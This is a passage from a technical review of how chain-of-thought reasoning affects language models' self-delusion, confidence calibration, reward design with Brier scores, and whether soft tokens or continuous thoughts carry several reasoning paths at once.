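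Low agreement would at least warn the user if the failed chains scattered over many wrong answers. The warning is weaker when failed chains give the same wrong answer, as Althoubi found they increasingly do, or when the question offers only two answers, as in ProsQA. The example also understates how well chains of words do, because real chains don't choose at random and can turn back from a dead end.

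### Taking one's own guesses as evidence

A further problem comes from how a model treats a guess after writing it down. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains the prize.

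The model then makes its own choice by sampling "box 1" with probability 1/2 and adding it to its input. Since every opened box in the records held the prize, it now predicts a prize with certainty, though the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Bayes' rule shows where the mistake comes from. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the choice of box. An expert's choice is evidence about the location:

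P(θ|a) ∝ P(a|θ) × P(θ)

The factor P(a|θ) is the chance that someone who knows θ would choose a. The model doesn't know θ, so its own choice carries no information about θ and the factor should drop out. Its belief about the location should stay at P(θ), which is 1/2 for each box. Statisticians write this corrected belief as P(θ|do(a)), where "do" marks a choice made from outside the process that produced the data.

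Averaging corrects one of the two false beliefs in this example. Half the runs conclude that the prize is in box 1 and half that it is in box 2, so the average probability for each box is correctly 1/2. But every run predicts that it will find the prize, so the average predicted chance of success is still 100%. Sampling many runs can therefore show that a model doesn't know which answer is right, but it can't correct a mistake that all the runs share. This matters when researchers ask a model to state its confidence, because every run might believe that the answer it just gave is correct.

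The effect can build up over several steps. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model samples machine 3 and treats that as the expert's choice, its probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 60% before it has seen a payout. This doubles its chance of choosing machine 3 again. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the model stuck with a wrong machine. When Ortega and colleagues removed the false evidence, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

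*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. A model asked who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell" at random. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model has learned to treat a name in the text as good evidence. It may then continue as though Maxwell were the author and add details to match.

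Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the input already reveals most of what the expert knew. A logic puzzle that states all its facts should therefore be safer than a question about a half-remembered fact. Their examples are small calculations that don't measure how often self-delusion affects real chains of thought.

One remedy is to train a model on its own choices and their results. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training eliminates the delusions in a simplified setting, and show that it reduces them in simple games. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to turn language models into assistants, may have a similar benefit. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also gives a model feedback on its own text, but it favours chains that agree, and the averaging defence depends on differences between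 chains.

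## Whether reasoning in words makes stated confidence more accurate

Writing a chain of thought pushes the probability a model assigns to its answer towards 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. But a user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model then produces that number with access to its whole chain of thought, including any doubts and alternatives it wrote down. Some researchers argue that this makes the number more accurate, and that reasoning in words therefore improves a model's knowledge of its own reliability.

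### Long chains and short ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, with ordinary models from the same four families. All had about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of factual questions and four of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, the model had to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and then pick one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%).

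Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated than the ordinary model in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built from the same network. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so the improvement didn't come from getting more answers right. For over 80% of its answers, the ordinary model stated a confidence in one of two brackets, centred on 85% and 95%. The reasoning model used a wider range, though it seldom went below 55%.

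Two details slightly weaken the count. It excludes calibration error on the exam questions, where one more comparison would go against the reasoning model. The main tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which is probably a copying mistake. The mistake matters because Qwen3 can switch its long reasoning on and off, which allows a comparison with the same weights. Qwen3 does have its own figures in a separate test, where the models chose a phrase without seeing the percentages. In that test, switching thinking on reduced its calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079.

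The ordinary models in this study also reasoned in words, so the study compares two kinds of written reasoning. By itself, this comparison can't show whether reasoning in words is better than answering immediately.

### What the extra text contributes

Yoon and colleagues' example is a question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen would have correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point in its chain of thought, but its confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

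To see whether such changes are useful, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning at 10% intervals, starting from 0%, and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the chain went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on one set of factual questions their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

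The researchers then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and asked R1-Distill-Qwen again for its answer and confidence. NonambigQA is the second set of factual questions.

| Chain the model received | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 | 0.782 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about its confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
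| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 | 0.837 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.689 | 0.618 |

A reasoning chain that goes straight to the answer leaves the model about as badly calibrated as no chain. Most of the benefit comes from considering alternatives, and thinking explicitly about confidence adds little. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than before. The model apparently uses the hedges to decide how high a number to give. Editing the chains is an imperfect test, because removing an alternative also removes the doubt it expressed, and the model had to continue from text it had not written.

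Ordinary models improved too when their instructions included three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. Calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. GLM-4's starting figure exaggerates its gain because it comes from a two-step procedure that suited the model badly. Its error was already 0.084 when it gave its answer and confidence in one response.

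These results are evidence against the idea that reasoning in words always reduces the range of answers a model considers. A model can write out a rival answer and evaluate it in its chain of thought, and that text can then affect its final confidence. But the ordinary models seldom did this, and reasoning in words improved their calibration little or not at all.

### Larger reasoning budgets

Yoon and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would improve calibration further, as it might if considering alternatives helps. They added "Wait," to the end of finished chains of thought, which made the models continue, but calibration didn't reliably improve.

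*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Averaged over all questions, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by about 11 points and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. But on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose more.

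Mei and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals the model's average confidence. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. They conclude that longer reasoning reinforces mistaken lines of thought.

But a perfectly calibrated model could show the same rise. Suppose that at low effort a model gives 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60 out of 100 right. At high effort it gives 80% to every answer and gets 80 right, including the original 60. It is perfectly calibrated both times, yet its confidence in the 20 answers that stayed wrong has risen from 60% to 80%. This makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but it isn't evidence of worse calibration. The SimpleQA result is better evidence, as is the finding that, with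 more effort, a larger share of answers had confidence above 85%, while accuracy fell among answers with confidence between 90% and 95%.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration first improves and then worsens as reasoning gets longer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Their figures don't support the title's claim that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence:

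| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.1% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points |

The model was least overconfident with the heaviest reasoning. Its average confidence stayed between 95% and 99%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy depended almost entirely on accuracy. The paper bases its argument on calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.104, but these can't be right if the gaps are right. Calibration error computed by sorting answers into bins can't be smaller than the overall gap. Without reasoning, that gap was 0.493, but the paper reports a calibration error of 0.044.

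Only 42% of the responses in the whole study could be scored, and a model may be less likely to give a usable number when it is unsure. The researchers also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only without reasoning. They call the evidence preliminary, and it isn't enough to establish how calibration changes with length, even in small models.

### Guessing how sure the experts were

The clearest case of harm from a larger reasoning budget comes from an unusual task. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists had rated their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers removed the ratings and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with reasoning budgets from zero to 24,576 tokens.

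Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 statements, each score has a margin of error of five or six points, so the early gain may be chance, but the later fall is less likely to be. The model's ratings were on average 6% higher than the scientists' without reasoning and 21.3% higher at 384 tokens. In a second test, of how strongly experts believe various substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and its ratings became more exaggerated.

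The task measures whether a model can identify how sure the scientists were, not how sure the model is of its own answer. Gemini could wrongly guess "high" with little confidence in that guess, and the test would not detect the low confidence. The results show that longer reasoning can make a model overrate the evidence for a claim, which is a different fault from misjudging its own reliability.

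Letting the model search the web helped far more than reasoning. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without search and 89.3% with it. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence is the main limit. But the IPCC prints each rating in brackets at the end of the statement, so a search that finds the statement may also find the answer. The gain therefore can't show how well the model judges evidence for itself.

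### When false alarms are costly

A confidence score can look good on average and still be useless as a filter. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied models that flag unsafe messages or unsupported answers. A company that blocks messages automatically may tolerate only one false alarm per 100 safe messages, so it sets the threshold high enough to meet that limit. Recall is the share of unsafe messages the model still catches at that threshold.

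For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to detect unsafe text, recall at this limit on false positives was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning generally raised overall accuracy, but it also moved scores to the extremes. In one example, the model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. If 2% of safe messages get scores that high, the filter needs a threshold above those scores, so it misses every unsafe message with the same score.

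Chegini and colleagues used answer-token probability for these figures, which implicit answer conditioning inflates. They also tested stated confidence with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and there the effect went the other way:

| Recall at 1% false alarms, QwQ-32B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

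The same chains made stated confidence better but the other measure worse. The improvement agrees with Yoon and colleagues, who measured only stated confidence. Stated confidence was still the weaker filter, with a recall of zero on several sets of messages. Models tend to state a few round numbers, and if more than 1% of safe messages get the top number, no threshold can separate them from the unsafe ones.

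Reasoning does not always make answer-token probability less reliable, either. On questions about Covid-19 research, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made few false alarms on them even without reasoning. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | What varied | Measure of confidence |
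|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Facts and exam questions | Kind of model, and how much of a chain it had written | Stated |
| Mei and colleagues | Facts, science and general knowledge | Effort setting | Stated |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' ratings | Token budget | Guess at someone else's confidence |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Trick questions | Wording of the instructions | Stated |
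| Chegini and colleagues | Detecting unsafe or unsupported text | Reasoning on or off | Mainly answer-token probability |

The effect of reasoning on calibration depends on the task because most models state high confidence whatever the question. If a model always says 90%, raising its accuracy from 60% to 75% halves its calibration error, from 0.30 to 0.15, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found that, for three of four models, calibration error fell almost exactly in step as accuracy rose across their question sets. Reasoning therefore appears to improve calibration on science problems, where it produces more right answers, but not on obscure facts, where it can't supply missing knowledge. Yoon and colleagues' factual questions are a better test of self-knowledge because accuracy on them hardly changed.

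The two studies also used different baselines. Yoon and colleagues compared long chains of reasoning with the short ones of ordinary models. Mei and colleagues had no ordinary model for comparison, and their lowest setting still included reasoning. Both sets of results would fit a pattern in which calibration could improve a good deal between a short chain and a moderately long one, then stay level or get worse.

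*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of a chain and the confidence that followed, and examined particular phrases associated with confidence as a possible cause. A role for phrasing is consistent with the large effect of removing hedges from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains. Cutting a chain short, as Yoon and colleagues did, shows an earlier stage of reasoning that the model wrote without a fixed budget, whereas an effort setting or a token limit may change how the model reasons from the beginning.

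On balance, long chains of reasoning that consider alternatives seem to make stated confidence more accurate than short, direct ones do. The evidence doesn't support the claim that each additional stretch of reasoning helps.

### Confidence before and after an attempt

Comparing a model's confidence before and after it reasons raises another difficulty, because the two numbers answer different questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish them as follows, where x is the question, r the chain and a the answer:

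- Before reasoning, confidence should equal P(correct|x), the chance that the model will solve the problem if it tries.
- After reasoning, confidence should equal P(correct|x,r,a), the chance that this particular answer is right.

Suppose a model solves a problem in five out of eight attempts. Before each attempt, the best estimate of its chance of success is 62.5%. Afterwards, its confidence should be higher for the five correct answers than for the three wrong ones, as far as it can tell them apart. The confidence before and after an attempt can differ and both be accurate. If they are, the average confidence after reasoning, over many attempts, equals the confidence before.

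Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more informative without reducing calibration error, so a study that reports only calibration error can miss the benefit. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time and give 60% as its confidence before every attempt. After reasoning, it might give 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and be right at those rates. Calibration error is zero in both cases, but the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.15 and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.81.

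Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence twice. The reward for the first number depended on how close it was to the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the reward for the second depended on whether the answer in that attempt was right. On mathematics problems, the smaller model's calibration error after reasoning was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method in which the model stated its confidence only once.

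The researchers also swapped the two targets. On the mathematics problems, this made no clear difference to the smaller model, whose calibration error was 0.024 with the targets swapped. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, both models had lower calibration error with the original targets. For example, the larger model's error on graduate-level science questions was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with them swapped. These results are stronger evidence than the mathematics results, because the researchers had used the mathematics test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

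On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one, so reading its own attempt helped it a little in judging whether the answer was right.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) made a similar comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which had such training for the experiment. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem, solved it step by step, and then rated its answer.

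| Model and task | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

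AUROC rose in five of the six cases, as one would expect if attempting a question gives a model useful evidence about its answer. The change in calibration error clearly exceeded the margins of error only on the logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4's calibration improved and Claude's got worse, so even the direction of the effect can depend on the model.

Asking a model to criticise its reasoning has also had mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave a finished chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and told it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

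### Rewards that pay only for being right

Some of the overconfidence in reasoning models may come largely from reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, rather than from reasoning in words. This training rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution and gives no reward for admitting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

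c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so if an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. That reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, it is 0.60 in both cases.

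The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would not work here. It penalises a confident mistake without limit, and adding it to the reward for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 for an honest attempt, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest attempt averages 0.25 and the deliberately wrong answer still gets 0.

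Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
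| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error equal to its error rate. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get these same scores. The correctness-only model's calibration improved on the familiar questions only because it got more of them right. Finlay and colleagues' models showed much the same pattern after training for correctness alone. The smaller one answered 78.9% of the mathematics problems correctly, with a calibration error of 0.211 and an AUROC of 0.502.

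A further test separates the effect of the reward from the effect of writing about uncertainty. Damani and colleagues ran both trained models with and without a passage analysing how the answer might be wrong. Calibration error on the familiar questions was as follows:

| Reward during training | Without the analysis | With the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| With the Brier term | 0.09 | 0.03 |

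The analysis helped in both cases, but changing the reward helped several times as much. All four versions still reasoned in words about the question, and the model trained with the Brier term was well calibrated, so reasoning in words can't be the main reason for the other model's overconfidence.

Damani and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the good calibration of the reasoning models in Yoon and colleagues' study, since many such models also learn from rewards for correctness. The length of the chains may explain the difference. Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model wrote about 92 tokens per question, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. R1-Distill-Qwen also learned by imitating a stronger model's chains, not directly from the reward. The decisive comparison would be to train models that write long, exploratory chains under each reward, but nobody in these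 studies did this.

Training with the Brier term also makes separate chains more consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question in different chains, its confidence in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that after this training the totals were close to 100% on familiar questions but still above 100% on unfamiliar ones. Weighting each chain's vote by its stated confidence also produced more accurate answers than a plain vote, whereas Althoubi had found no reliable gain from confidence weighting in models without this training.

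### More recent models

Work from 2026 suggests that larger models are still overconfident and that reasoning effort does not affect overconfidence consistently. Two studies asked models for a range that should contain an unknown number with a given probability. One of them, *QuantSightBench* (2026), tested forecasting. More reasoning effort generally improved the ranges, but GPT-5.1's improved little. The ranges from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro contained the true number less often than they should have at all three probabilities tested (80%, 90% and 95%).

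*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no overall trend with reasoning effort across nine reasoning models. Ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so at most 44% of the time. Models that didn't reason were about as overconfident, which is evidence that the chain of thought doesn't cause the overconfidence.

Stated confidence may also reflect how firmly a model has settled on its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than a measure based on token probabilities did. But it followed the model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. A long chain of reasoning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more useful, though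 that confidence still partly measures commitment.

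## Whether continuous thoughts hold several paths in trained models

Zhu and colleagues proved, using weights they chose by hand, that a model can in principle search a graph with blended vectors. The case against reasoning in words also depends on trained models using their vectors in a similar way. If a model receives a blend of "Anna" and "Ben" but continues as though it had received only "Anna", it has committed to Anna as firmly as a model that wrote her name.

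### Reading the layers with the logit lens

To find out whether Ben survives, researchers have to look inside the network before it produces its next word. Most of them use the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies W, the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores, to the hidden state h⁽ˡ⁾ from an earlier layer l:

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(Wh⁽ˡ⁾)

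This gives a list of token probabilities for each layer. If the most likely tokens at layer 5 include some that fit Anna and some that fit Ben, but those at layer 20 fit only Anna, the network has apparently dropped Ben between those layers.

Training fitted W to the last layer, so the lens can miss Ben if an earlier layer represents him in a direction that W doesn't detect. A network that is merely undecided would also show a split, so a split doesn't prove that the network is holding several paths. Experiments that change a vector and measure the effect on the output are stronger evidence.

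### Soft tokens behave like their likeliest word

Wu and colleagues ran QwQ-32B with soft tokens on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and recorded nearly a million steps. They compared what the network predicted next when given the whole blend, only its most likely token, or only its second most likely token. The blend and the most likely token gave nearly identical predictions. Predictions from the blend and the second token often differed about as much as two sets of predictions can.

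This is unsurprising, because most soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the weights in QwQ's soft tokens had an average entropy of about 0.26 bits, roughly that of a 96–4 split between two tokens, so at a typical step the alternative has little weight to lose.

Wu and colleagues therefore also tested balanced blends. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different continuations, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed tokens from both continuations. After that, the second token's continuation faded and only the first's remained. The network seems to start computing both continuations and then drop one.

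Rizvi-Martel and colleagues went further and gave equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens. By the middle layers, QwQ's hidden states were still similar to those produced by the most likely token alone, presumably because the earlier text favoured it. The other tokens had some effect, though. With three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems fell from 97.1% to 94.0%, and the average chain grew from 4,326 to 5,388 tokens.

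They also found that many of the token pairs QwQ blended had nothing to do with rival solutions. The uncertainty was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{". They suggest that useful parallel reasoning would have to blend whole strategies, not single tokens.

### The greedy feedback loop

If the most likely token determines what the network predicts next, the next soft token is again built around that token's most likely continuation. Wu and colleagues call this loop the "Greedy Pitfall". Suppose a chain contains ten choices, each split 60–40. Ordinary sampling takes the more likely branch all ten times in only 0.6% of chains, but soft tokens would lead the model to do so in every chain.

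Their traces fit this description. The most likely words in a chain of soft tokens overlapped much more with the output of greedy decoding than ordinary sampled chains did. The overlap shrank as the chains got longer, so the soft tokens did gradually move the reasoning away from the greedy path.

The researchers also measured accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the averages they report.

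| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, greedy | 71.6% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Words, sampled | 78.5% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Soft tokens | 72.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Soft tokens with Gumbel noise | 79.6% | 83.0% | 83.4% |

Three of these averages don't match the individual scores, which average 71.5% for plain soft tokens in the first model, and 83.6% and 84.6% for noisy soft tokens in the other two. Correcting them doesn't change which method beats sampled words.

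The greedy loop explains the first column well, since soft tokens scored about the same as greedy decoding and far below sampling. It doesn't explain QwQ, where greedy decoding was as good as sampling and soft tokens were worse than both. Blended inputs may themselves lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reported small gains from soft tokens, but when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the test on QwQ, soft tokens scored slightly lower, with at best 96.8% against 97.1% on MATH-500 and 76.3% against 77.3% on AIME.

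### Putting the lottery back

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add randomness to the weights. For each token i with probability pᵢ, they draw a random number gᵢ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and compute

weightᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. For example, Anna might start at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4, with τ = 0.5. If the random numbers are 0.2 for Anna and 1.1 for Ben, the weights become 0.27 for Anna and 0.73 for Ben, so Ben now leads. Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, Ben has exactly a 40% chance of leading in each draw, the same as his chance of being picked by ordinary sampling.

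With this noise, soft tokens beat sampled words in all three models. The gain was about one point in the first model and, if the individual scores are right, somewhat more in the other two. The researchers chose τ = 0.5 from seven values because it worked well, which may account for some of the gain. With another kind of noise, which produced either nearly pure tokens or nearly unchanged blends, soft tokens beat sampled words in only one model.

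The success of added noise does not support the claim that the model follows several paths at once. If the leading token dominates the blend, noise that changes which token leads works like sampling a word, except that a small remainder of the other tokens is mixed in. The noise's success suggests that the random sampling Zhang and colleagues removed was useful. Wu and colleagues accept that the blend may help in other ways, because it carries more information than a single word.

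### Coconut without its thoughts

Soft tokens are a kind of input the model was not trained on, whereas Coconut trains its model to use continuous thoughts. Other models matched Coconut on ProsQA without continuous thoughts, but they were separate networks, so their results couldn't show whether Coconut used its continuous thoughts.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deleted the thoughts from the same trained network's input and checked which of the two answers in the question the model then assigned the higher probability.

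| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On these 300 questions, removing the thoughts lowered the score by at most one point. The thoughts could still contain a search, so the researchers also applied the logit lens to GPT-2's thoughts. The final answer dominated from the first position onward. In the model trained on written reasoning, the next correct step dominated until the end, when the answer did. The researchers conclude that Coconut finds the answer while it reads the question, then copies it from thought to thought.

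This may be compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that Coconut split its probability almost equally between "lempus" and "grimpus", despite the apparent conflict. They got that split by making the model write a sentence after its first thought, and a model may know where a route ends but still be unsure which step to write first.

On 17 of 500 test questions, however, the model was right only when it had its continuous thoughts, and the lens showed no dominant answer at the start. The thoughts may therefore matter on a few questions that the model can't solve as it reads them.

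On ProntoQA, where the model judges a statement true or false, the lens gave the correct label a probability of about 93% just before the first thought. The figure dropped to about 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards. The vectors at those positions probably don't encode the label in a form the lens can read. It is less likely that thinking lowered the model's confidence in the correct label.

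### Small models that need their thoughts

In the third experiment, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. They trained each network to output the first node on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on, and never showed it a full written solution.

In one run, a two-layer network trained this way scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. The averages over three runs were 96.0% and 30.9%. At each step, the lens showed the largest share on the correct next node and a good deal of the rest on the other neighbouring nodes, similar to what Zhu and colleagues had found in their own small network.

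So the network needs these thoughts to answer correctly. But its 13.8% accuracy without them is far below the 50% that guessing between the two answers would give, so it must often have named some other node or favoured the wrong answer. It had learned to name a different node after each number of thoughts, so removing them all may have led it to name the wrong one. The fine-tuned models only had to choose between the two answers, which makes the contrast between their one-point loss and this network's 81-point loss look larger than it is.

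Even if a model needs a continuous thought, it may not need the rival nodes in that thought. To test this, someone would have to remove only the rival nodes from the vector and see whether accuracy fell on questions where the leading node was wrong.

Deeper networks relied on their thoughts less. With twelve layers, average accuracy over three runs was 71.7% with thoughts and 54.4% without, although accuracy without thoughts varied widely between runs. The lens again showed the answer appearing early in the deeper networks. The accuracy averages, from an appendix, suggest that extra depth often leads networks to take shortcuts, although the paper's main text says it doesn't.

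### Is it the width of the vectors?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues propose that success in these small models depends on width, the number of values in each hidden state. This would agree with the proofs by Zhu and colleagues and by Gozeten and colleagues, which both require enough dimensions to keep the stored items apart.

Their main experiment made the networks deeper and narrower at the same time, so that the total number of parameters stayed close to 15 million. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve. But they had also trained deeper networks without narrowing them, and the two sets of results are almost the same:

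| Layers | Full width (768) | Narrowed to keep the size constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 96.0% (width 768) |
| 4 | 96.9% | 91.8% (width 544) |
| 8 | 83.4% | 81.6% (width 384) |
| 12 | 71.7% | 72.4% (width 320) |

Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the extra depth, perhaps because deeper networks are harder to train this way.

The evidence that width matters is stronger when depth stays fixed. Two-layer networks scored 64.9% with a width of 64, 75.4% with 256, 91.6% with 384 and 96.7% with 768. They also depended heavily on their continuous thoughts only at widths of 256 or more. At a width of 64 or less, adding layers never raised accuracy above 68.3%. Each graph in this test has about 28 nodes, so the trained networks needed far more than one dimension per node.

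But hidden-state width can't explain why large models drop the second of two tokens. QwQ's hidden states contain 5,120 numbers, which is more than enough to represent both Anna and Ben.

### Does ordinary training cause the collapse?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that large models learn to turn any blend of tokens into something close to a single token because of pretraining, the initial training in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining rewards the model for putting a high probability on one token.

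They tested this on Pythia-1B, a model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They blended randomly chosen tokens in equal amounts and measured the entropy at each layer. The entropy dropped sharply in the last layers of the finished model, but stayed close to the maximum in a copy with random weights. The entropy at the final layer fell gradually across the published copies as training went on.

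The comparison with random weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because an untrained network hasn't learned which token comes next and would spread its probability widely after a single word too. It would be better to compare blends with single words in the same trained model. The two models' results also fit together poorly, because Pythia's entropy fell in the last layers, whereas QwQ's prediction had already settled on one token by the middle ones.

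The researchers acknowledge that next-token training can't be the only cause. When they first trained a small network to write its reasoning and then trained it with continuous thoughts, the thoughts still contained several candidates.

### Training a model to blend

Wu and colleagues' criticism applies to models that never learned to use soft tokens. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, agree with it and train the model instead. (This is a different Deng from the one whose method deletes written steps one token at a time.)

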